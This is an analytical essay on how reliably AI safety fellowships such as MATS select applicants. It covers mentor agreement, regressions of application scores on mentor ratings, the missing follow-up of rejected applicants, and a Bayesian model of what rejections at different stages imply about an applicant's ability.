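### How far the comparison holds

Suppose two mentors with identical needs each choose ten people from the same hundred applications, and their judgments correlate at 0.25, about the level of single grant reviews. If their scores follow a bell curve, their lists will share about two names on average. Random lists would share one, and a correlation of 0.6 would give about four.

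Mentors may do better than grant reviewers because they have more information. They can set a test, ask follow-up questions and read references from people who have worked with the applicant. Fellowship pools are probably also more varied, since they include beginners with hardly any research experience, and selectors agree more easily when applicants differ widely. This variety helps less at MATS, where the central screen removes many of the weakest applicants before mentors start reading.

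Other differences from NeurIPS suggest more disagreement among mentors. NeurIPS assigned at least three reviewers and a more senior member to each paper, whereas one mentor may decide alone. MATS mentors together ranked 24 percent of the people who reached them, which is close to the normal NeurIPS acceptance rate, but the average stream ranked under 3 percent of its own applicants. NeurIPS was about that selective when choosing papers for talks or special mention, and its two committees hardly agreed on those.

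NeurIPS committees were all meant to answer the same question, so their disagreements came from standards, chance and error. The most important difference is that MATS mentors also have different projects to fill. Some of their disagreement is useful information about where an applicant fits, but the NeurIPS figures can't be used to estimate how much. MATS streams also aren't fully independent, because mentors can see the same model-written recommendations and test results. When two mentors choose the same person, both may have relied on the same score.

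Some inconsistency can help applicants. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if selectors are bound to make errors, it may be better for their errors to differ, because otherwise the same kind of paper would be wrongly rejected every time. An applicant with an unusual background has a better chance with ten mentors of varied tastes than with ten who follow the same rubric.

MATS could measure how reliable its selection is with fairly little effort. It could give the same fifty applications to the mentors of two streams with similar projects, hide the composite scores and the model's recommendations from them, and compare their selections.

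## Whether selection predicts later research

Even if every mentor chose the same people from the same applications, those people might not do better research than the ones turned down. A selection score is evidence of an applicant's research ability only if it predicts the quality of later work for everyone who applied, since most applicants are rejected. MATS has compared applications with later mentor ratings and publications, but both exist only for people it admitted.

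The composite score from summer 2026 hasn't been tested even that way. That summer's cohort had no ratings or papers when the analysis was done, so the evidence comes from people who applied under older procedures.

### Applications and mentors' ratings

MATS ran a regression for each of three cohorts to find the weighted mix of application features that best matched the mentors' ratings. For cohort 7.0, the features were the coding score, the level of education, and the numbers of familiar, applied and expert items on the résumé. For the next two cohorts, MATS added four scores from human reviewers, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the mix accounts for. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others if each of the three résumé counts is one feature.

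| Cohort | Fellows | Features | R² | Average R² if the features were random numbers | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Two of the R² figures are above the 25 percent limit in the analyst's summary, but all three are themselves too high. A regression picks its weights after seeing the ratings, so it finds some pattern even in random numbers, and it finds more when there are many features and few people. With 9 features and 55 fellows, random numbers would account for 9/54 of the variation on average, or 17 percent. The usual adjustment, where n is the number of fellows and p the number of features, is:

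adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

After this adjustment all three figures are under 25 percent, so the summary is roughly right, but by accident. Only the cohort 8.0 result is clearly more than luck. The cohort 7.0 result is no better than noise, and random features would match the cohort 9.0 result about one time in ten. A stricter formula, which estimates how well the same weights would predict the ratings of new fellows, gives about 10 percent for cohort 8.0 and zero for 9.0. The samples are also in some doubt, because the MATS overview lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two of these cohorts instead of 57 and 67.

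The human reviewers' four scores alone give a more stable estimate because there are fewer of them. They explained 16 percent of the variation in the mentors' ratings in cohort 8.0 and 18 percent in cohort 9.0, and the adjustment lowers both figures to 12 percent. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35 between the reviewers' combined scores and the mentors' ratings.

### Correcting for range restriction

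Range restriction pushes the figures the other way, because mentors rated only fellows. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among fellows, and u is the standard deviation of the score among all applicants divided by its standard deviation among fellows. If r is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 1.0 among applicants but 0.7 among fellows, then u is 1.43. The numerator is 0.50 and the denominator is 1.06, so the corrected correlation is 0.47. The score would account for 22 percent of the variation in ratings among all applicants, compared with 12 percent among fellows.

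The correction assumes that ratings rise with scores along the same straight line below the cut-off as above it, and that they vary equally around that line. Nobody can check either assumption, since mentors never supervised the people below the cut-off. The correction also assumes that the program selected on this score alone, which MATS didn't do.

Selection at MATS probably narrowed the range of scores less than in the example. According to MATS, the average of the four reviewers' scores in cohort 9.0 predicted who got an offer with an AUC of 0.72. If scores follow a bell curve and about 12 percent of applicants got offers, the spread of fellows' scores would be about 93 percent of the applicants', and the correction would raise the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.37. The other formula, used earlier for the coding test, allows for mentors choosing partly on other grounds. It gives about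 0.44 if the admission decision correlates at 0.4 with later ratings, but that 0.4 is a guess.

At a correlation of 0.44, about 65 percent of the applicants in the top half of reviewers' scores would also be in the top half of mentors' ratings, if mentors had supervised everyone. A careful human reading of an application would then be somewhat informative, but far from perfect.

### What mentors' ratings measure

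All of this assumes that mentors' ratings of fellows are accurate. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tested how distinct mentors' ratings of four qualities are. In the four cohorts from 6.0 to 9.0, the best single overall score captured 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the four ratings, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected if they were unrelated. The average correlation between two ratings was therefore roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

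The analyst calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. Hoffman et al. explain that personnel researchers long treated a failure to distinguish between qualities as a sign of poor ratings. Here the ratings may rise together partly because a fellow who does good research probably also gains skill and knowledge. MATS could separate the two explanations by having a second person rate the same fellows independently. The ratings also don't entirely reflect a single impression, since a second pattern accounts for 21 to 23 percent of the variation in the table, although the analyst puts it at 10 to 15 percent in the text and advises against interpreting it.

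The ratings also don't vary much. The MATS averages were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and in each cohort the middle half of fellows were within two points of each other. The mentor giving the rating had usually picked the fellow, which might make the ratings more generous.

A better measure of research quality would agree with other evidence of it. Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers' grades for it barely agree with mentors' ratings or later publications. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations between the grades and mentors' ratings of +0.23 in cohort 7.0, +0.11 in 8.0 and +0.06 in 9.0. The correlations between the grades and whether a fellow later published were +0.08, −0.03 and +0.04. The analyst concludes that mentors' ratings are the cleaner measure. That may be right, since mentors see months of work, but low agreement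 doesn't show which measure is less accurate. An application score that predicted mentors' ratings perfectly could still be almost useless for predicting the plan's grade.

### Predicting publications

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used the same kinds of features to predict whether fellows published anything after the program, an outcome that at least doesn't depend on the mentor's opinion.

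| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.88) |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 (0.54 to 0.94) |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 (0.56 to 0.97) |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) |

The table is hardly evidence that applications predict publication, because the analyst tested each model on the people used to build it. Nine random features would be expected to reach an AUC of about 0.75 for cohort 9.0, the same as the real ones, and between about 0.7 and 0.9 for the other cohorts. The ranges in the table don't strengthen the evidence, because they come from resampling the same few people. The analyst calls the AUCs moderate signal and warns that they are probably optimistic, which may understate the problem.

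The reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed most to the models for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. It is plausible that people who have published will publish again. The analyst considers the score the most consistent signal and recommends keeping it. But there is no separate figure for how well the score predicts later research on its own, and the size of its contribution is unreliable because the models fit so much noise.

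*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post by a researcher who has received many rejections and also worked at several safety organisations, is more pessimistic. It lists education, grades and number of publications among the "relatively weak indicators of research success" that reviewers notice most. The post describes one person's experience and was written in about four hours, but the MATS figures don't contradict it.

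The publication figures have two further problems. Fellows from cohort 9.0 had about six months to publish, while those from 6.0 had about two years. MATS also listed people who took part more than once under their latest cohort, and cohort numbers such as 6.1 appear to mark those who stayed for the funded extension. In that group, 94 percent published, compared with 62 percent of those listed under 6.0. The models for the first three cohorts seem to leave out the people who stayed on, who were probably among the strongest fellows.

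### The missing follow-up of rejected applicants

Range restriction and the missing comparison would matter much less if someone had tracked rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 AI safety programs, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, Astra, ERA, MARS, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

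Thomas-Walters is a professional evaluator who is new to the field and has no stake in any of the programs. The audit used AI to find and extract claims, and Thomas-Walters checked every figure against the live page. That check wouldn't catch a study the search had missed, and an audit of public material can't count private studies. Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, commented that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail internally but never made the work public. Still, nobody seems to have produced a published follow-up in a long discussion that involved people who run these programs. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and wasn't among the 17, said it had none and would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

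Instead of using a comparison group, programs ask participants what would have happened without the program. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* found that 68 percent of alumni had published alignment work during or since the program. Seventy-eight percent of those asked said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and the question doesn't apply to applicants who never got in.

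Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which would compare applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a later gap between them would be mostly the program's effect. The main outcome would be whether applicants work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which can usually be found online. The admission scores already exist, but programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to reuse them.

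Thomas-Walters says every program scores its applicants numerically, but SPAR and AI Safety Camp let individual mentors choose, so they may have no single score or cut-off. Small samples are also a problem. If about half of such applicants end up working in the field, comparing the 126 people who got MATS offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list would reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. Thomas-Walters recognises this and suggests pooling several programs.

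Another limitation of the proposal is that it would measure only how much a program helps people near its cut-off. An applicant would learn more from a study of whether rejected people with higher scores later did more or better research. That is the easiest way to find out whether scores below the cut-off predict later research. Program effects wouldn't distort the result, at least for people who didn't get in elsewhere. MATS has composite scores for over 1,500 unsuccessful empirical applicants from summer 2026, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

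Kidd objected in the comments to a more drastic idea, choosing fellows by lottery from the best applicants. He said that mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also thinks every cohort counts when powerful AI may be only a few years away. These are fair reasons against a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters replied, studying old applications wouldn't change who gets in or slow anything down. Another commenter noted that a program could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Registering the method publicly beforehand would reduce that risk.

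The closest thing to a long-run check in this field is a small set of ratings cited by Thomas-Walters, in which a senior researcher judged the promise of 60 junior safety researchers at first and again later. The average rating hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

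### Longer records from doctoral admissions

There is better evidence from universities. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to one leading economics doctorate between 2013 and 2019. They used public information to find out where applicants enrolled, including those the program rejected. For those who applied from 2013 to 2015, they also recorded who became an assistant professor. They built one score from standardised test results and another from referees' ratings and letters.

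Both scores predicted getting a job at a top-ten department five or six years later, but only the referees' score still did after accounting for the rank of each person's doctoral program. Referees often disagreed about the same applicant, so even noisy opinions can be informative when an application has at least three of them. A degree from one of a dozen elite American universities mattered more than either score.

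That last finding makes the study harder to interpret. A top academic job partly reflects research ability and partly the tastes of hiring committees, who may be impressed by the same names as admissions committees. Bai and colleagues can't separate the two. MATS reports that the 40 fellows in cohort 9.0 with a referee from academic machine learning had a lower average rating (7.18) than the other 46 (7.67), though this was one of several comparisons and the difference may be chance.

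Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, found a more discouraging result for courses that train doctors as researchers. They studied 4,659 alumni of programs across the United States, and 593 graduates of two universities for whom they also had the admissions committees' overall scores. None of the application measures, including grades and entrance-test results, predicted how people did in training, how much research they did later or where they worked, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths.

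The economists followed rejected applicants and found a link, while the medical researchers studied admitted people and found none. Range restriction could explain the difference, but so could the different measures, since referees' opinions drove much of the economics result. Either way, finding no link among admitted people doesn't prove that the same measures are useless across a whole applicant pool, and the same limit applies to MATS's weak figures.

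### What the programs select for

Some people in the field think the programs select for the wrong abilities. On LessWrong, one prominent critic argued that MATS increasingly picks people who can run machine-learning experiments over people with strategic judgment, meaning a sense of which problems matter for preventing a catastrophe. The critic thought the typical participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that by the end of a program half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic blamed money and prestige, because the employers with the most of both want machine-learning skill, so mentors look for it and applicants supply it.

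The critic also argued more generally that as a program becomes desirable, more people shape their applications to whatever it measures, and the measures lose their meaning. If so, a falling acceptance rate is not reassuring, because it shows that more people have a reason to tailor their applications.

MATS's leadership replied that technical ability had risen consistently, judging by mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. It said it felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards. It agreed that many mentors now care mainly about carrying out research, and called this a feature. Many of them think people can learn strategy on the job. It rejected the claim about half of the fellows, and suggested that demand for strategic knowledge may rise again as AI carries out more of the research.

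The records only partly support the reply. Mentors' average ratings were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0, the latest that could have been rated when MATS made the claim. The average then rose to 7.52 for cohort 9.0, which may be a real improvement or may be luck. The coding scores are weak support because they predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. Ratings can't settle the dispute, because if mentors increasingly want good engineers, a rising average would show that they are getting them, which the critic already accepts.

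Some evidence also counts against the critic. In summer 2026, mentors ranked applicants whose priorities among AI risks matched MATS's about four times as often as those whose priorities matched least, so the process didn't ignore views about risk. But an applicant can agree with MATS without having good judgment, and can read MATS's views before answering. One person who attended cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 thought quality had gone down slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the earlier cohort.

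If the critic is even partly right, the programs' decisions are least informative about people whose main strength is choosing problems. One mentor in the same discussion said fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily assess, even when a mentor would prefer them to think. This mentor had deliberately chosen people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills had looked for such mentors, found it "incredibly difficult", and felt unsure about applying.

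## How much a rejection should change an applicant's estimate

Selection seems to depend only loosely on research ability, but it does depend on it, so a rejection is some evidence about an applicant's ability. People tend to read too much into it. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions people who gave up on AI safety after MATS and one other program rejected them. With a few assumptions about how selection works, applicants can calculate roughly how much a result should change their estimate of their own ability.

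### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the part of probability theory that governs how new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with *odds*, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance. The rule is:

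new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under the two hypotheses. For a positive medical test, it is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses and the odds don't change.

An applicant can compare two hypotheses that aren't opposites, such as "I am at the 95th percentile of the people who applied" and "I am at the median". Suppose she thinks these equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1, and then gets a result with a likelihood ratio of one half. Her odds fall to 1 to 2, and her probability of being at the 95th percentile falls from 50 to 33 percent.

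The rule leaves the starting odds to the applicant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who start with different beliefs can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence. An overconfident learner and an underconfident one should therefore multiply their starting odds by the same ratio, though that ratio is hard to estimate.

### A simple model of selection

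Suppose every applicant has an ability q and receives a selection score s. Both follow a bell curve across the pool, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a q of 1.64 puts someone at the 95th percentile. The correlation between ability and score is r. If r were 1, the program would rank applicants perfectly by ability, and if it were 0, its selection would be no better than random. The program admits the top 5.7 percent by score, the share of applicants who got offers from MATS in summer 2026, so the cut-off is a score of 1.58.

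Applicants with ability q have scores that average r × q and vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Their chance of getting in is the chance of scoring above 1.58:

P(admitted given q) = Φ((r × q − 1.58) / √(1 − r²))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. If r is 0.5, applicants at the 95th percentile score 0.82 on average, which is 0.76 below the cut-off. Dividing −0.76 by the standard deviation of 0.87 gives −0.87, and Φ(−0.87) is about 0.19, so such an applicant has about a 19 percent chance of scoring above the cut-off.

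| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer at the median | 4.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Chance of an offer at the 95th percentile | 12.7% | 19.1% | 27.4% |
| Chance of an offer at the 99th percentile | 17.8% | 31.5% | 52.7% |
| A rejection multiplies the odds of "95th percentile" against "median" by | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| An offer multiplies them by | 2.6 | 5.6 | 20 |

If r is 0.5, the best applicant in a hundred has a 32 percent chance of an offer. Even if r were 0.7, which is higher than the evidence from MATS supports, a program would reject nearly half of such applicants.

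The last two rows are likelihood ratios. With r at 0.5, an applicant at the 95th percentile has an 81 percent chance of rejection and a median applicant has a 97 percent chance, so the ratio for a rejection is 81 divided by 97, or 0.84. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be at either level would lower their estimate of being at the 95th percentile from 50 to 46 percent after a rejection. An offer would raise it to 85 percent.

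An offer should raise this applicant's estimate much more than a rejection should lower it, because offers are much rarer. Before the result arrives, she has about an 11 percent chance of an offer. Her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the 50 percent she started with. The small chance of a large rise therefore has to balance the large chance of a small fall, and that fall is too small to settle the question.

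One rejection will change a badly calibrated belief only slightly. An overconfident learner who puts the odds that he is at the 95th percentile at 9 to 1 would still put them at about 7.5 to 1 afterwards. An underconfident learner who gives himself a 10 percent chance of being at that level would lower it to 8.5 percent. An offer would change the underconfident learner's estimate much more, raising it from 10 percent to 38 percent, but he is also the least likely to apply.

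### Early and late rejections

In the model, the average ability of any group of applicants is r times the group's average score. Rejected applicants have an average score of −0.12, so with r at 0.5 their average ability is 0.06 standard deviations below the pool's average, which is about the 48th percentile. The difference is small because 94 percent of the pool is rejected. Even with perfect selection, a rejection would lower an applicant's expected ability by only 0.12 standard deviations. Most applicants also know how far they got, which this estimate doesn't take into account.

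The stage makes a large difference. In summer 2026, 36.5 percent of MATS applicants reached the mentors' stage. If the same score decided both stages, the model gives these averages with r at 0.5:

- People cut before the mentors' stage average −0.30, about the 38th percentile.
- People who reached mentors and then got a rejection average +0.42, about the 66th percentile.
- People who got offers average +1.0, about the 84th percentile.

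A late rejection should therefore raise an applicant's estimate of their ability relative to the rest of the pool. Reaching the mentors raises expected ability from 0 to +0.51, and the mentors' rejection then lowers it to +0.42. Applicants feel the rejection more because it comes last and ends the process, but it changes the estimate less. Reaching the mentors multiplies the odds that an applicant is at the 95th percentile rather than the median by about 2.1, and the later rejection multiplies them by 0.81, for a combined factor of 1.7. A rejection before the mentor stage multiplies the same odds by 0.44.

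Whether a late rejection is good news depends on what the applicant believed before. Someone who thought she was average should think a little better of herself, but someone who was sure she belonged in the top few percent learns almost nothing, because applicants at the 95th and 99th percentiles are about equally likely to get a late rejection.

These are averages, and ability varies widely within each group. About 38 percent of the people cut before the mentors' stage would be above the pool's median ability, and about a third of those rejected late would be better than a randomly chosen person with an offer. SPAR tells applicants that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small, and these estimates support that for applicants who got close.

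### Five rejections in one season

Many people apply to several programs at once. If the programs' errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. Five rejections from programs as selective as MATS, at 0.84 each, would multiply the odds by about 0.41. Someone who began with a 50 percent chance of being at the 95th percentile rather than the median would end with a 29 percent chance. About 35 percent of people at the 95th percentile would be rejected by all five programs, compared with 84 percent of people at the median.

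Multiplying is valid only if the results are conditionally independent, which is rarely true of applications. Newman and Kohn (2018) explain this condition in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a chapter from a textbook on medical diagnosis. Among sick people, a misleading result on one test must not make a misleading result on the other more likely, and the same must hold among healthy people.

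One worked example uses two signs of Down syndrome on a prenatal scan. One sign has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other 27.8, so if they were independent, their combined ratio would be 194. In data on 5,556 fetuses, the actual ratio was 68.8. For a fetus with a 6 percent chance of Down syndrome before the scan, finding both signs raises the chance to 81 percent, while multiplying the two ratios would give 92.5 percent. The signs overlap because some healthy fetuses develop slowly, which produces both at once.

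Newman and Kohn list several reasons why tests overlap, and two apply directly to fellowships. The tests may measure the same thing, as two programs do when both read the same résumé. The people with the condition may also differ from one another, as capable researchers do when some have publications and well-known referees and others have neither. The second group, which includes many self-taught applicants, will get misleading rejections from one program after another for the same reason.

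Applicants reuse much of their material across programs. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes using one résumé for every program except SPAR, and advises people to work hard on the general MATS form because the answers can mostly be reused for similar questions on other programs' forms. If the shared material undersells the applicant, every program that reads it will underrate them for the same reason.

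The model can include this by letting the errors in different programs' scores correlate, where error is the part of a score that has nothing to do with ability. The table gives the combined likelihood ratio for five results, again comparing the 95th percentile with the median at r = 0.5. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors at any two programs.

| Five results | Separate errors | Half the error shared | All the error shared |
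|---|---|---|---|
| Five rejections, stage unknown | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Five cuts before the mentors' stage | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

If all programs make the same errors, the last four of five rejections add no information to the first. In the middle column, five results count for about as much as two or three independent ones. That is probably closer to the truth, although nobody has measured how much the programs' errors overlap.

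The drop is much larger in the bottom row. With half the error shared, someone who started at even odds and was rejected early five times would have a 14 percent chance of being at the 95th percentile. Each late rejection, by contrast, raises the odds.

One offer from a program that accepts 5.7 percent of applicants is stronger evidence than nine separate rejections from equally selective programs, if the applicant doesn't know at which stage any of the rejections came. Applicants will underrate themselves if they record only their rejections, or if they dismiss offers as luck but accept rejections as accurate judgments of their ability.

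### Mismatch and scarce places

Some rejections have little to do with ability. A mentor may need an economist, or the money may run out. Suppose half of all applicants would be rejected however good they were, because they didn't fit the streams they chose, and the program accepts 5.7 percent of the whole pool by picking the best of the others. A rejection then multiplies the odds by 0.87 instead of 0.84, a small change because a rejection was already weak evidence. An offer multiplies them by 4.0 instead of 5.6.

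Early cuts lose far more of their value as evidence when some applicants are mismatched with the streams they applied to. If a mismatch left half the pool with no chance of reaching mentors, an early cut would multiply the odds by 0.85 instead of 0.44. If it affected only one applicant in five, the figure would be 0.57. How much an early cut should change an applicant's estimate therefore depends on how well their background suited what they applied for. If a physicist applied only to streams on language-model experiments and lost points for distant experience, the cut is mostly evidence of a poor match with those streams.

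A shortage of places works differently, because it raises the cut-off for everyone. The table shows the model's figures at different acceptance rates, with r still at 0.5.

| Acceptance rate | Chance at the median | Chance at the 95th percentile | A rejection multiplies the odds by | An offer multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 0.96 | 11 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 11.1% | 0.90 | 7.4 |
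| 5.7% | 3.4% | 19.1% | 0.84 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 29.8% | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 16.6% | 49.1% | 0.61 | 3.0 |

The smaller the share of applicants a program accepts, the less a rejection from it means. A rejection from a program that accepts 1 percent is almost no evidence, while one from a program that accepts 20 percent is worth noticing. Many applicants nevertheless take the rejection from the most famous program hardest. An applicant who mainly wants to find out where they stand would learn more from applying to a less selective program, provided it judges applications as carefully.

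yeedrag's season shows how the figures combine. By the rates yeedrag gives, MATS accepted about 8 percent, SPAR 18 percent and ERA 1 percent. The MATS rejection multiplies the odds by 0.79, the SPAR offer by 3.1 and the ERA offer by 11, for a total of about 28. That is too high, since two of the programs saw the same résumé and the ERA rate is one applicant's recollection, but no reasonable correction would make the season bad news. The SPAR result also shows how much depends on recording it correctly. Had SPAR's mistaken rejection stood, yeedrag would have multiplied by 0.63 instead of 3.1.

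### How far to trust the model

The model treats ability as one quantity. This is partly justified because MATS mentors' ratings of different qualities mostly rose and fell together, but different kinds of streams select for different qualities. MATS found that streams studying the inner workings of AI models gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. For streams that test what AI models can do, higher marks for soft skills were associated with a slightly lower chance of selection. A mathematician rejected five times by control streams has therefore learned about their ability as judged by those streams' criteria. The fitted weights come from small groups in one cohort, so the details may be wrong, but the general pattern matches what mentors say they look for.

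A second assumption is that every stage uses the same score, but MATS made most of its early cuts using a composite score, and mentors then made their own choices. If the early cut and the mentors use separate scores, each correlating at 0.5 with ability but with unrelated errors, the average ability of people rejected late is only slightly lower, at +0.40 instead of +0.42.

Whether the early cut measures ability at all matters much more. If it were no better than a lottery, reaching the mentors would be no evidence of ability. A late rejection would then lower the odds, multiplying them by 0.67 instead of 1.7, and an early rejection would leave them unchanged. This is still possible because the composite score hasn't been tested against later research, though mentors did choose more often from the upper half of the scores. Because of their coding-test results, MATS advanced 14 people whose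 composite scores fell short. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that the composite cut some applicants mentors would have wanted.

The third difficulty is that "the pool" means whoever applied that season. Someone at the median of MATS applicants might be well above the median of people who have finished an introductory course, many of whom never apply. About a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had also applied to MATS in an earlier round. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2 percent of these returning applicants and 6.2 percent of first-timers. So the model's "median applicant" mixes two rather different groups, and neither has exactly the chance the model assigns.

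A test can also be more informative for some groups than for others. Newman and Kohn describe a study of 366 adults in which doctors used a dipstick to check for urinary infections. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 among patients whose symptoms already pointed to an infection and 2.5 among the rest. A fellowship's screen may likewise sort people with conventional research backgrounds better than it sorts the self-taught, or the reverse, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

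The value of r is a guess. In earlier MATS cohorts, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.44 with mentors' later ratings, which suggests that 0.5 is slightly generous for the written application. Tests, interviews and mentors' reading may add something, but selectors disagree often enough that r is unlikely to be far above 0.5. A range of 0.3 to 0.5 seems reasonable. At 0.3, each result should change the estimate less. An early cut multiplies the odds by 0.68 instead of 0.44, and a late rejection by 1.4 instead of 1.7.

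The MATS analyst drew a related conclusion from the same ratings, that selection can at best identify the people least likely to succeed and that ordering the top fifth is largely guesswork. If so, early cuts are more informative than the model assumes, and late decisions are less informative. The ratings can't confirm this because nobody rated the people at the bottom.

Finally, bell curves are only a convenient assumption. If 5 percent of applicants were far better than everyone else, the program might recognise them easily. A rejected applicant could then conclude that they weren't in that group, but would learn very little about where they ranked among the other 95 percent.

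### Whether a rejection is a judgment of potential

Programs generally tell applicants not to take a rejection as a judgment of their abilities. SPAR says a rejection "isn't a judgment on your potential to contribute to AI safety", because mentors often have more strong applicants than places and look for particular skills. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* goes further, urging people to apply for things they feel sure they won't get. It supports this mainly with examples from researchers' careers. The researcher who wrote it applied twice for an OpenAI internship and never got an interview. Beth Barnes, who later ran a project on evaluating AI models at the Alignment Research Center, never reached the interview stage for any internship at a large technology company.

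These stories show that good researchers get rejected, but they come from people who succeeded. Strong applicants get strings of rejections quite often, as the 35 percent figure shows, but weaker applicants get them even more often, and most people with five rejections can't tell from the letters which group they are in.

One discouraged applicant argued the opposite on the Effective Altruism Forum. The applicant expected chances to be very lopsided, because if there are more exceptional candidates than places, a minority has a substantial chance and most people have next to none. The post *Stop Applying And Get To Work* encourages people with repeated rejections to start useful work without waiting for permission. A commenter there makes the same complaint about programs that invite everyone to apply, and guesses that applicants without experience really have "a <1% chance".

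The model's results match the commenters' view of how unequal the chances are. With r at 0.5, applicants in the most able fifth have a 16 percent chance of an offer, compared with about 0.5 percent in the least able fifth and about 1.5 percent in the lower half as a whole. With r at 0.7, the chance in the least able fifth would be less than 0.1 percent. MATS's records show a similar spread when applicants are sorted by composite score, though that spread is somewhat inflated.

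A single rejection tells an applicant little, even when chances are unequal. If most applicants have almost no chance and the best have one in five, most of the best are rejected too. Repeated rejections are more informative when they come at a stage that strong applicants usually pass. In the model, 71 percent of applicants at the 95th percentile reach the mentors, compared with 35 percent at the median, so a strong applicant should be more surprised by a rejection before that stage than by a final one. Four or five early rejections in a row, from programs that suited the applicant and received different materials, would be real evidence that the applicant was not yet competitive. SPAR also says on the same advice page that a rejection sometimes means an applicant should build skills before trying again.

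The two positions are closer than the word "potential" makes them look. A selection score reflects what someone has done and can show now. Barnes, who has since hired people, says that managers usually want to know how fast a person will grow, and that this is even harder to judge than present skill. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about how good an applicant could become. That is a reason to keep learning, but not to assume that the next application will go better without any change.

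### Reading one's own results

As with test scores, an applicant should write down their odds before the result comes, then multiply them by the ratio in the one row of the table below that describes how far they got. Someone who starts at even odds and is cut by MATS after the first screen would multiply by 0.48 to 0.74, which leaves a 32 to 42 percent chance of being at the 95th percentile. If several programs saw much the same application, their results should count for less than the product of their ratios, with five results counting as two or three. Applicants who chose streams far from their background should move the ratio for an early result most of the way back towards 1.

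An applicant also needs to decide how low her estimate would have to fall before she changed her plans. Newman and Kohn apply the same reasoning to medicine, where a doctor needs a second test only if some result could move the probability past the point where the treatment would change. Suppose an applicant would give up a year of full-time study only if her chance of being at the 95th percentile fell below 30 percent. If she starts at 50 percent, one rejection at an unknown stage lowers her estimate to 46 percent and shouldn't affect her plan. Five separate rejections would lower it to 29 percent, just below her threshold.

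The figures use the summer 2026 shares from MATS and would differ for a program that takes more or fewer people. The likelihood ratios compare an applicant at the 95th percentile with one at the median. Average ability is measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, with r = 0.5.

| Result | Share of applicants | Average ability | Ratio if r = 0.3 | Ratio if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
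| Failed the first screen | 9.6% | −0.89 (19th percentile) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Passed the screen, cut before the mentors' stage | 53.9% | −0.19 (42nd) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Reached mentors, but no test, interview or ranking | 12.9% | +0.26 (60th) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
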